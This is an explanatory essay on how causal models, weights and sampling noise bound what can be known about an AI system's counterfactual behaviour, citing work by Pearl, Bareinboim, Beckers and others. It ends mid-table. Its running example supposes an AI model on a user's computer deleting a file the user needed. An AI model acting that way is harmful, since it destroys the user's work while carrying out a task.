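# Known weights and unknown environments: where uncertainty about an AI system's counterfactual behaviour lies

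## Causal models and the limits of what data can show

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something about it had been different. People ask such questions about AI systems mostly after something has gone wrong. Suppose an AI assistant with access to a user's computer deletes a file the user needed, and someone asks whether it would still have deleted the file if the user had asked for a backup first. The session log can't settle this, because the user never asked for one. Experiments and logs of other sessions may help, but only up to a limit, which researchers worked out mostly with patients and drugs in mind.

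Assistants of this kind run on a language model, a neural network that continues text. Its *weights* are learned numbers that, together with the network's architecture, determine the function it computes. The *prompt* is the text the network reads before it answers. Here it includes the user's request, any standing instructions, and whatever the assistant has read from the disk so far. The network reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and *sampling* is the random draw that picks one.

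The usual tool for making counterfactual questions exact is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts:

- background variables, which enter from outside and which the model does not explain;
- modelled variables, which it does explain;
- a function for each modelled variable, which computes its value from its causes;
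- a probability distribution over the background variables.

All the randomness is in the background variables. Once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else. In the file case, the modelled variables might be whether the user asks for a backup and whether the assistant deletes the file. The background variables would include the user's habits, the contents of the disk and the random numbers used in sampling. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) expresses a language model in this form, with the sampling noise as the background variable.

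### Observing, intervening and imagining

A structural causal model can express three kinds of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged as a ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers how often the assistant deletes files in sessions where the user happened to request a backup. Doing covers how often it deletes files when an experimenter inserts a backup request into randomly chosen sessions. The two rates can differ, because people who ask for backups may be careful people who set different tasks. Neither rate answers the imagining question, which is whether the lost file would have survived if the user had requested a backup, because that question is about one particular session in which the user made no request and the file was lost.

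Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented medical example in which the three kinds of question have very different answers. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, and everyone else who takes it dies. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show. An observer finds that 74% of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears highly effective. In an experiment, 25% would survive if everybody took the drug and 40% would survive if nobody did. The counterfactual question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug, and the answer is about 2%.

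That last figure comes from a procedure in three steps.

1. *Abduction* infers the background variables of the case from what happened in it. Among untreated patients who died, 2.17% were resistant.
2. *Action* sets the variable in question to its new value, whatever its usual causes would have made it. Here every one of these patients gets the drug.
3. *Prediction* runs the functions forward again with the inferred background. Treated patients live exactly when they are resistant, so the answer is 2.17%.

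The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that this procedure is the definition of a counterfactual in a causal model, not merely a way to estimate one. Simpler questions are special cases of it. As *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out, the procedure gives an observational answer without the action step and an interventional answer without the abduction step. According to *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025), abduction is usually the most demanding step because it works backwards from outcomes to hidden causes.

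### Two models that no experiment separates

The procedure needs the functions, and data alone rarely supply them, as a small example shows. Let X be 1 if the user asks for a backup and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the assistant deletes the file and 0 if not. Let U be a fair coin flip that nobody observes. In model A, Y equals U, so the request makes no difference. In model B, Y equals X XOR U, which is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match, so the request always reverses what the assistant does.

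| Hidden coin U | A: Y if X=0 | A: Y if X=1 | B: Y if X=0 | B: Y if X=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row has probability one half, so every column averages 0.5. Whether an experimenter sets X to 0 or 1, they see deletions half the time under every model. A million more trials would estimate this rate more precisely but would not show which model is true.

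In the session where X was 0 and Y was 1, abduction gives U=1 under both models. Changing X to 1 and running the functions forward gives Y=1 under A, so the file would have been lost anyway, and Y=0 under B, so a backup request would have saved it. Suppose a second hidden coin, which comes up heads with probability *k*, selects A's rule on heads and B's rule on tails. Every experiment still returns 0.5, but the chance that the file would have been lost anyway is now *k*, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

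Bareinboim and colleagues use a near-identical pair of models about a patient who took a treatment and died. The general observation is older. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) notes that several sets of functions can underlie the same probabilistic model, each with its own counterfactuals. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, explain that the difficulty arises because the evidence (no request, file deleted) contradicts the action (a request), so no experiment can reproduce both at once.

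### How far experiments narrow the answer

Experiments still rule out many possibilities. Suppose the outcome has probability *p* under the actual setting of X and *q* under the alternative, and that X is unconfounded, meaning that nothing that influences X also influences the outcome by another route. An experimenter guarantees this by setting X with a coin toss. Among the cases with the actual setting, let *r* be the share in which the outcome would occur under both settings.

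- The overlap cannot be larger than either group, so *r* ≤ min(*p*, *q*).
- The share with the outcome under at least one setting is *p* + *q* − *r*, which cannot exceed 1, so *r* ≥ max(0, *p* + *q* − 1).
- Having seen the outcome occur, we are somewhere in the share *p*, so the chance that it would still have occurred is *r*/*p*.

Hence

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)/*p* ≤ chance it would still have occurred ≤ min(*p*, *q*)/*p*.

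In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) derived the equivalent bounds for the opposite event, that the outcome would *not* have occurred, and showed that the bounds are sharp, meaning that no one can tighten them without further assumptions.

| *p* (actual setting) | *q* (alternative) | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
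| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the A/B example, where the bounds exclude nothing. In the third row, the assistant deletes files in 10% of sessions without a backup request and in 2% of sessions with one. At most a fifth of the deletions would then have happened anyway, so a user who lost a file can fairly say that a request would probably have saved it. Courts have long reasoned similarly, often holding an exposure responsible for a disease when it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, absent confounding, a doubled risk puts the probability that the exposure was necessary at one half or more. In the last row the bounds are equal, because the outcome never occurs under the alternative. They are also equal whenever *p* or *q* is exactly 1. The range is narrow when *p* is close to 1, meaning that the outcome that occurred was nearly certain beforehand.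 But predictable behaviour doesn't narrow the range when the outcome was a rare exception to it. If the assistant deletes files in 1% of sessions under either setting, the bounds for a lost file run from 0 to 1, as they do for the fair coin.

Extra assumptions can close the gap. The common one is monotonicity, which in the file case means that a backup request never causes a deletion that would not otherwise have happened. Under this assumption, the third row is exactly 0.20 instead of a range. Model B violates monotonicity, even though the assumption sounds harmless. Data can sometimes refute it (for example, if *q* is larger than *p*), but no trial can establish it. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) therefore treats it as an assumption rather than an experiment that someone could run.

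More detailed data also help, though often modestly. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) recounts a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which Kuroki and Cai bounded the probability that a patient would have the outcome if treated but not if untreated. Without further information, the bounds were 0 and 0.237. Computing them separately within groups of similar patients and then averaging lowered the upper bound to 0.168 and left the lower bound at 0.

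### The causal hierarchy theorem

The A/B pair is the normal case. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost every structural causal model, complete observational data leave some questions about interventions open, and complete experimental data leave some counterfactual questions open. Many counterfactual probabilities are still identifiable, meaning that every model that fits the data and the stated assumptions gives them the same value. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

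There are exceptions. If Y simply copies X, with no hidden variable, experiments reveal the counterfactuals too. Engineers build such systems on purpose, so "probability zero under a random draw" is a poor guide to how often they occur among machines, though a better guide to what data can establish. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a companion theorem that no statistical test can verify any assumption that would in general license counterfactual conclusions from experiments. Support for such an assumption has to come from elsewhere, for instance from inspecting the machine's internals. Where nobody can do that, *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats the counterfactual part of a model as an arbitrary and unfalsifiable choice, and separates it from the part that experiments can test.

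The theorem still applies when a powerful neural network is trained on the data. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that suitable networks can represent any structural causal model, but that fitting one to lower-level data almost never guarantees correct answers at higher levels, because many networks fit the data equally well and disagree about those answers. This result concerns networks trained to model some other mechanism, not cases where the network is itself the mechanism under study.

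The claim that experiments cannot measure counterfactuals needs one qualification, because an experiment can measure some of them directly. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) describe auditors who suspect that an automated speeding-ticket system penalises red cars. A car's colour may also affect how other drivers behave around it, and so how fast it goes. The auditors therefore want to know how the system would have treated a blue car if it had looked red but moved exactly as it did. They can find out by recolouring the car in the footage, because colour reaches the system only through the pixels.

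Raghavan and Bareinboim also worked out which other quantities experimenters can obtain this way, assuming that a unit passes through any given mechanism at most once. A patient who has taken a drug, for example, cannot go back and not take it. Under that assumption, even this richer data leaves some counterfactuals undetermined, and for those *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) gives tighter bounds instead of exact values. The assumption is natural for patients but much less so for a program that an engineer can restart from a saved state.

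### When the causal model is known

All of these limits apply to people who have data about a mechanism but not the mechanism itself. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who holds the full causal model can answer all three kinds of question by computation. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, illustrate this with a diet X and a health outcome Y, where Y equals X XOR U and the hidden U is 1 with probability 0.3. An experimenter would learn that Y=1 has probability 0.7 at X=1 and 0.3 at X=0. From those results, the chance that a person with X=1 and Y=1 would have had Y=1 at X=0 can only be bounded between 0 and 0.43. Someone who can read the functions can work out, with no further data, that U must be 0 for this person and that Y would therefore have been 0.

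"Full" includes the distribution over the background variables. In the drug example, the 2.17% depends on how common resistance is as well as on the functions. But if the doctors had known whether a particular patient was resistant, the functions would have been enough for that patient.

Limits on computation differ from limits on data. A question is non-identifiable when the available data and assumptions are compatible with more than one answer, as in the A/B example, where no amount of computing time would help. It is intractable when what is known determines the answer but working it out takes too much computation. For example, a model with 200 hidden coins has about 10^60 background settings, which is too many to sum over one at a time even if every function is known.

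If standard algorithms can tractably answer ordinary queries on a causal model, they can tractably answer counterfactual ones too. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, studied algorithms whose running time grows exponentially with treewidth, a measure of how densely the variables are connected. To answer a counterfactual, these algorithms use two copies of the model, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world, which share the same background variables. Han and colleagues proved that this doubling raises a treewidth of *w* to at most 2*w* + 1. The running time for a counterfactual query is therefore at worst roughly the square of that for an ordinary query on the same model.

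How much we can say about the deleted file depends largely on which parts of the causal model we have. One view is that a network's weights fully specify its functions. A related view is that the open questions are about how the user, the disk and everything else outside the network would have responded.

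## The view that a network's weights fix its counterfactual behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, routinely treat a neural network as a structural causal model whose functions they already know. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) states this idea in a heading, "the compute graph is the causal graph". A compute graph shows which numbers in a network feed into which others. In the causal model, the input text supplies the background variables, and the modelled variables are the outputs and the *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the network computes. Each layer is a function from earlier values to later ones.

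Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, proved that every feedforward network (one whose connections never loop back) has a corresponding structural causal model. They called the correspondence trivial. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, lists what determines the functions in such a model: the weights, including the constant added at each unit, and the fixed non-linear rule each unit applies.

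On this view, nobody has to infer the functions from data, so the causal hierarchy theorem does not stand in the way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about such a model. McGrath and colleagues describe their situation as almost the opposite of most causal analysis. They know the causal model with complete certainty, can read every variable at once, and can intervene as often as they like. And the network itself adds no randomness. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that once the input and the intervention are fixed, so are all the activations and the output. (Sampling comes only afterwards.)

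### A network small enough to work by hand

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives a network of three units that computes XOR. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. Leaving out a final ReLU that makes no difference here, the network is:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

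| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the network has run on (1,0) and returned 1, and someone asks what it would have returned if x2 had been 1. Nothing has to be inferred in the abduction step, because the log contains both inputs. Setting x2 to 1 and running the functions forward gives h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0. The calculation uses no data from other runs.

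An investigator can also intervene inside the network. On input (1,1), forcing h2 to 0 leaves h1 at 2, so y = 2. This correctly describes the mechanism, but no input produces that state, because h1 = 2 always comes with h2 = 1 and y never exceeds 1. Bleher warns that setting activations to zero usually creates such states, and that the resulting distortion can disturb several parts of the computation at once.

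Another way to read "if h2 had been 0" is to keep the functions fixed and ask which inputs would have led to that value. *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term *backtracking* for counterfactuals of this kind. In the XOR network, the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) both give h2 = 0 and y = 1, while (0,0) gives h2 = 0 and y = 0. The answer is therefore 1 or 0 instead of 2, and choosing between them requires a further rule, such as changing as few inputs as possible, which here gives 1. The weights determine an answer only once the questioner specifies exactly what changes.

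The same operations work on large networks. McGrath and colleagues took a language model with seven billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a player plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt, ran the rest of the network forward, and measured how the score of the model's top answer changed. They repeated this for every layer. Later layers often compensated for the damage, restoring about 70% of the lost score in the middle of the network, so a small change in the output does not prove that a layer was doing little. The researchers had not expected this compensation, but they did not need to model it in advance because running the network forward includes it automatically.

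### Revealing the hidden coin

If we know the functions, we can also answer the question about the deleted file that no experiment could answer. If x1 is the backup request, x2 the hidden coin and y the deletion, then the XOR network is model B, where a request reverses the outcome. Model A is the network y = ReLU(x2), where x1 has a weight of zero. Anyone who reads the two networks' weights can tell which is which.

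In the session under investigation, the user made no request (x1 = 0) and lost the file (y = 1). Suppose the weights are those of the XOR network.

1. With x1 = 0, h1 equals x2 and h2 is 0, so y equals x2. Since y was 1, the coin was 1.
2. Set x1 to 1 and keep the coin at 1.
3. Then h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0, so a backup request would have saved the file.

Nobody logged the coin, and its probability played no part in the calculation.

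This works because, for a given x1, the two values of the coin produce different outputs. Language models have a similar property in their internal states, but not in their replies. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that different prompts lead to different hidden states (the lists of activations at each position in the text), and gives a method that recovers the exact prompt from them. Methods that work from the model's reply usually recover only an approximation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, only one prompt fits the hidden states, and the difficulty is in computing it efficiently. An investigator could therefore reconstruct a missing prompt from saved activations, but often not from the reply alone.

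### What the weights leave out

A full causal model also includes a probability distribution over the background variables, which the weights do not supply. That distribution matters whenever the log is incomplete and the recorded part is consistent with more than one input.

The unit h2 alone illustrates this. When each input is 0 or 1, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes AND, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Jurafsky and Martin use the same weights for their AND unit. Suppose an assistant deletes old files only when the user asks for a clean-up (x1) and the disk is nearly full (x2), but the log doesn't record whether the disk was nearly full.

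| Logged x1 | Logged y | What x2 must have been | y if x1 had been different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | equal to x2 |

The first two cases are settled. In the third, the user didn't ask for a clean-up and the assistant deleted nothing. If the user had asked, the assistant would have deleted files only if the disk was nearly full, so the answer is the probability that the disk was nearly full, given that the user didn't ask.

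Suppose 300 of every 1,000 sessions involve a nearly full disk, and users ask for a clean-up in 240 of those and in 70 of the other 700. Of the 690 sessions without a request, 60 had a nearly full disk, so the chance that a request in one of them would have led to a deletion is 60/690, or about 9%. The overall figure of 30% would be too high, because users with nearly full disks are more likely to ask. These numbers describe users and disks, and can't be read from the weights. If the log also recorded how full the disk was, they would be unnecessary.

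Even when every log is complete, calculating a rate requires a probability distribution over inputs. In the XOR network, let *p* be the probability that x2 is 1. Setting x1 to 1 gives y = 1 with probability 1 − *p*, and setting it to 0 gives y = 1 with probability *p*, so the average effect of x1 on y is 1 − 2*p*.

| *p* | Average effect of x1 on y |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 |

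The weights are the same in all three rows, and changing x1 reverses y in every individual case. But x1 can appear to encourage deletion, prevent it or do nothing, depending on how often x2 is 1. Chattopadhyay and colleagues face the same issue when they calculate average effects for trained networks. They average over the other inputs as they occur in the data and assume that the inputs do not cause one another.

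Asiaee therefore asks researchers to state the distribution of inputs behind every rate they report. They can then estimate the rate by running the network on *n* inputs drawn at random from that distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)). By this formula, getting within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. More runs make the estimate more precise for the distribution the researcher chose, which may differ from the inputs that users send.

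Researchers disagree about whether the causal model should include an input distribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the causal model as the network together with an input distribution, and excludes systems without a fixed one. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out because the networks they study are deterministic. McGrath and colleagues include a distribution in their formal definition, so their "complete certainty" can only be about the functions. Certainty about the functions is enough to determine the network's counterfactual behaviour on a single recorded prompt.

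The inputs may also depend on one another. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, describe a network that predicts from five yes-or-no facts whether a loan applicant will default. One applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, and the network puts the risk at 0.66. In the causal model that Strobel and colleagues assume, this applicant's high expenses result from the high income, so if we ask what the risk would have been without the high income, the expenses entry should change too. The network can compute a risk with or without that second change, but choosing between the two requires knowledge about applicants, which Strobel and colleagues take as given.

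In a case study of a US food-assistance programme, ignoring the links between inputs more than doubled the median number of causes reported for a prediction. Of the causes reported that way, 14.9% were spurious according to the assumed causal model.

### When the claim holds

The weights settle what a network would have computed in a particular case if these conditions hold:

- **The investigator knows the complete input.** For an AI assistant, this includes the standing instructions, the conversation so far, and every file and tool result the network read. To settle which words the assistant would have produced, and not just their probabilities, the investigator also needs the random numbers used in sampling. If something is missing, the rest of the record has to determine it, as it did for the hidden coin.
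- **The weights stay fixed.** If the developer updates the model between the incident and the investigation, a re-run tests a different function.
- **The question is not about how training would have gone otherwise.** The weights are the result of one training run. They do not determine what weights other training data would have produced.

The condition about fixed weights still allows questions about a specified change to them. Changing the −2 in the XOR network to −1 gives y = 1 at (1,1), which turns the network into OR, and this can be worked out without an experiment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts changes to inputs, activations and weights as interventions, and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. But the question "what if the developer had fine-tuned it on other data?" does not specify the new weights. Finding them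 would require the data and the training procedure, and running the training. Chattopadhyay and colleagues limit their claim in the same way, to causal relationships "given a learned function".

The claim covers only what the network would output, not whether the network is right about the world. Changing the income entry shows how the predicted risk would change, but not whether the applicant would have been more likely to repay. McGrath and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming networks form causal models of their training data. Having the functions also doesn't amount to understanding them. Geiger and colleagues say that low-level facts are typically not transparent to humans, and it is a further question whether the weights settle anything about a model's beliefs or goals. Each calculation also covers only one stated input, and there are far more possible inputs than anyone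 could run.

Even with these limits, a network's counterfactual behaviour is much easier to investigate than a person's. Suppose a human assistant had deleted the file. A manager could ask whether they would still have deleted it after a request for a backup, but the answer would be a guess. The manager could stage the situation again with the request included, but the assistant would remember the first occasion and what came of it. Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state, or read and set every neuron in their brain. Geiger and colleagues write that researchers can measure and manipulate neural networks with perfect precision, unlike "weather, brains, or economies".

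An engineer can load the same weights, supply the recorded input with one change, and compare the two outputs. The first run doesn't affect the second. This avoids the difficulty that Shpitser and Pearl described, because the evidence and the action no longer have to hold in the same run. The engineer can't rerun the user who typed the request in this way.

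## Whether random sampling and hardware reopen the question

Unlike the XOR network's output, a language model's reply depends partly on chance, because the sampler, the software that picks each token from the network's probabilities, works at random. When an engineer reruns a recorded prompt with one change, the sampler also makes a new random draw. If the two replies differ, the reason may be the change to the prompt or just the new draw.

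Suppose an assistant has to decide whether a file is safe to delete, and its next token is either "yes" or "no". "Yes" has probability 0.6 under the actual prompt and 0.3 under an alternative prompt, and the sampler picked "yes". Under the bounds for experiments, the probability that it would also have picked "yes" under the alternative prompt can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The weights don't narrow this range, because they supply only the two probabilities that the bounds already use.

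### Samplers that no test can tell apart

A standard sampler draws a number *u* uniformly at random between 0 and 1. It then adds up the tokens' probabilities in order and picks the first token that takes the total above *u*. The table shows two versions of this sampler, and a third that draws a separate number, *v*, for the alternative prompt.

| Sampler | "Yes" under the actual prompt if | "Yes" under the alternative if | Chance of "yes" again |
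|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" always comes first | *u* < 0.6 | *u* < 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The likelier token comes first | *u* < 0.6 | *u* ≥ 0.7 | 0 |
| Separate number for each prompt | *u* < 0.6 | *v* < 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three samplers return "yes" 60% of the time on one prompt and 30% on the other, so nobody could tell them apart by counting replies. But they differ in their counterfactual behaviour. In the second row, no value of *u* is both below 0.6 and at least 0.7, so a "yes" under the actual prompt guarantees a "no" under the alternative.

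Someone who has the weights but not the sampler's code therefore faces the A/B problem again, this time inside the model. Anyone who can read the code can see which row applies. Researchers have taken three positions on whether the answer should depend on this detail.

### Rebuilding the sampler and reusing its noise

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) want the imagined run to use the same randomness as the real one. They illustrate this with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and samples the rest with new randomness, the model may then thank the user for asking. With the original randomness, it might say that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the first reply.

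To define "the same randomness", they replace the usual sampler with one that uses the Gumbel-max method. This sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the *t* with the largest log *p*(*t*) + *g*(*t*)

The numbers *g*(*t*) come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. This ensures that each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so the model's visible behaviour doesn't change. The noise becomes a background variable in the causal model, and an engineer can hold it fixed while changing the prompt.

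Here are two possible draws for the yes/no example. The logarithms of 0.6 and 0.4 are −0.51 and −0.92, and those of 0.3 and 0.7 are −1.20 and −0.36.

| Noise for "yes" | Noise for "no" | Totals under the actual prompt | Totals under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.99 and −0.72: "yes" | 0.30 and −0.16: "yes" |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.01 and −0.72: "yes" | −0.70 and −0.16: "no" |

Only the difference between the two noise values, "yes" minus "no", matters. Under the actual prompt, "yes" wins when this difference is above −0.41, which happens with probability 0.6. Under the alternative, "yes" wins when it is above 0.85, which happens with probability 0.3. Any difference above 0.85 is also above −0.41, so if the model answered "yes" to the actual prompt, the chance that it would also answer "yes" to the alternative is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. For a single choice between two tokens, Gumbel-max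 always gives the highest value that the bounds allow.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random-number generator at every step, which takes far less memory than saving the noise for every token in the vocabulary. They can then recreate the noise exactly, so each counterfactual has a single answer. Saving only the seed, the number that starts the generator, would not be enough, because they restart generation partway through a text and the random numbers would no longer line up with the original positions.

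If nobody saved the sampling noise used to generate a text, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* gives a way to infer it afterwards. This is the abduction step, and it goes through the text one token at a time.

1. Draw a total for the token that actually appeared. When the scores are log probabilities, this total follows the standard Gumbel distribution, whichever token won.
2. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log probability, allowing only values below the winner's total.
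3. Subtract each token's log probability from its total. What remains is a set of noise values that would have produced the observed text.

Adding this noise to the log probabilities from a changed prompt or an edited model gives a counterfactual text. Many sets of noise fit the same original text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactuals. In the yes/no example, half of them are "yes".

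### Counterfactual stability

Many other samplers would also reproduce the model's probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues chose Gumbel-max because it satisfies *counterfactual stability*, which means that another token can replace the observed one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor. Suppose "A" has probability 0.6 and "B" has 0.4, and the sampler picks "A". If a changed prompt moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, a stable sampler must still pick "A", since it would be odd for a change that favours "A" to make the sampler drop it. Gumbel-max guarantees this because "A" already had the higher total, and the change only increases its lead.

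In the yes/no example, the probability of "yes" falls by half and the probability of "no" grows by a factor of 1.75, so stability permits a switch from "yes" to "no". If the sampler had picked "no", then "no" would have been certain under the alternative as well.

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on two models with about eight billion parameters each, using 2,000 questions. They replaced one token in each answer and regenerated everything after it. The regenerated text stayed closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they sampled afresh. In one story, they kept the noise the same and renamed a captain from Lyra to Maeve. The opening sentences stayed the same, but the new name changed the ending from a lost treasure to a reunion with a lost love.

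Reusing noise also helps find the side effects of editing a model. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* describes an edit meant to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. On unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, the edited model's text differed from the original by roughly 10–15% in edit distance, a measure of how many changes turn one text into the other. With fresh noise, two samples would usually differ even without the edit, which would hide an effect of this size. The edit was also less reliable than intended. Among the counterfactuals for 75 texts that placed the museum in Paris, 45.4% still placed it there.

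Some results depend on the choice of sampler, though. Chatzi and colleagues had a model invent census records and then changed each person's sex. Most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men, although the median incomes of the two groups were equal. Any sampler with the same probabilities would give the same average change over many such records, but the share of people whose income stays exactly the same could differ.

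### Treating the choice as irreducibly random

Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), rejects the hidden noise. In his causal model, the mechanism for each token is a probability distribution given the text before it. No background variable determines the outcome in advance, so there is nothing to infer and carry over into the imagined case.

On this view, we learn from an observed run only that the sampler chose this token given this exact preceding text. If the imagined run reached the same text, it would have the same next token; otherwise, the ordinary probabilities would apply.

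Beckers then proves that the counterfactual distribution is the distribution of a fresh run. The proof relies on the fact that a language model chooses each new token based on the entire text so far, including the prompt. Once the prompt changes, every later token has a different text before it, however similar the rest may be, so none of the observed choices carries over. An engineer can therefore just run the new prompt, and in the yes/no example the answer is 0.3. Beckers calls this the *simple semantics*.

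The result would not hold for every random process. In a board game where the next move depends only on the current position, a changed opening might lead back to a position from the actual game. On Beckers's general account, the move that followed that position would then happen again, so a fresh run would give the wrong distribution.

The method needs no access to the weights or the sampler, so anyone who can send prompts to a model can estimate its counterfactuals. Estimates for long replies may take a great many runs.

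### Replaying the actual random numbers

Computers usually sample with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that turns a seed into a sequence of numbers that look random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a model's output is determined once the weights, the text, the sampling procedure, the generator's state and the numerical environment are fixed.

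On the literal reading, the causal model includes this generator. The yes/no question then has a definite answer, which anyone with the seed can find by replaying the run.

Beckers objects that such answers depend on trivia. Suppose the sampler takes its seed from the clock and someone ran the prompt on a Tuesday. The answer to "What would the model have said to a different prompt?" may then change if we add "on a Wednesday", though nobody who asks the original question is asking how the random number generator responds to the date. Beckers also thinks the approach is impractical, because language models keep no record of their sampling.

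That practical obstacle has shrunk. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, accepts a seed with each request and, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, uses 42 by default. The answer then no longer depends on the date, but 42 is just as arbitrary, and a seed of 43 might have produced a different answer.

SGLang's developers also changed its sampler to add Gumbel noise computed from the seed, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Gumbel-max is then the actual sampling mechanism. The Gumbel-max answer and the literal answer agree as long as the noise depends only on the seed and the position in the text.

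### What each side says against the others

Beckers mainly objects that the Gumbel-max approach changes the sampler but still treats the result as the same model. If the sampler's details matter, researchers should study the original sampler, and if they don't, hidden noise is unnecessary. He adds that favouring outcomes close to the original is unhelpful for some purposes. For example, someone explaining a reply often looks for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different reply, and reusing the noise makes such changes harder to find.

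Beckers also argues that Gumbel-max adds assumptions beyond stability. In an example he takes from earlier work, three tokens have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the sampler picks the middle one. Under the alternative, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. A fresh run samples from these probabilities, while Gumbel-max gives 0.35 for the first token and 0.65 for the third. Both answers satisfy stability, and he sees nothing in the observation that would justify the shift.

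Defenders of the method concede part of this. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* says the choice of noise rests on precedent, since researchers have long used similar models of how people choose between options. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that stability doesn't suit every application, and that their guarantee can fail when the sampler considers only the most likely tokens, as many samplers do.

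Beckers suggests that anyone who wants stability could impose it directly, by sampling afresh and ruling out the switches that stability forbids. In the yes/no example, this gives a 0.3 probability that an actual "yes" stays "yes" under the alternative prompt, because stability permits the switch to "no". But if the sampler picks "no" under the actual prompt, which happens 40% of the time, stability rules out "yes" under the alternative. Averaged over both cases, the probability of "yes" under the alternative is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, although the model's real probability is 0.3. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, regard a match between these two probabilities as a requirement for any well-defined method. With two tokens, only an answer of 0.5 satisfies both this requirement and stability, so Gumbel-max is less arbitrary here than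 Beckers's three-token example suggests.

Pona and colleagues object to reusing noise for a different reason, which is that a token's meaning can change with the scene. In their example, a text game, option 2 means hiding from a bear in the original scene but facing a lion in the alternative one. If the model chose option 2 in the first scene, reusing the noise makes option 2 more likely in the second, so a cautious choice counts as evidence for a reckless one. Their method instead infers the kind of action the model chose, such as cautious or courageous, and carries that over rather than the token. It needs only samples from the model. The categories can come from an expert or from a second language model that finds them automatically.

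The case against the fresh-run view is that it discards what happened. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* holds that new samples answer a question about interventions, not about the particular text under discussion. How much this matters depends on the probabilities:

| "Yes", actual prompt | "Yes", alternative | Bounds | Fresh run | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
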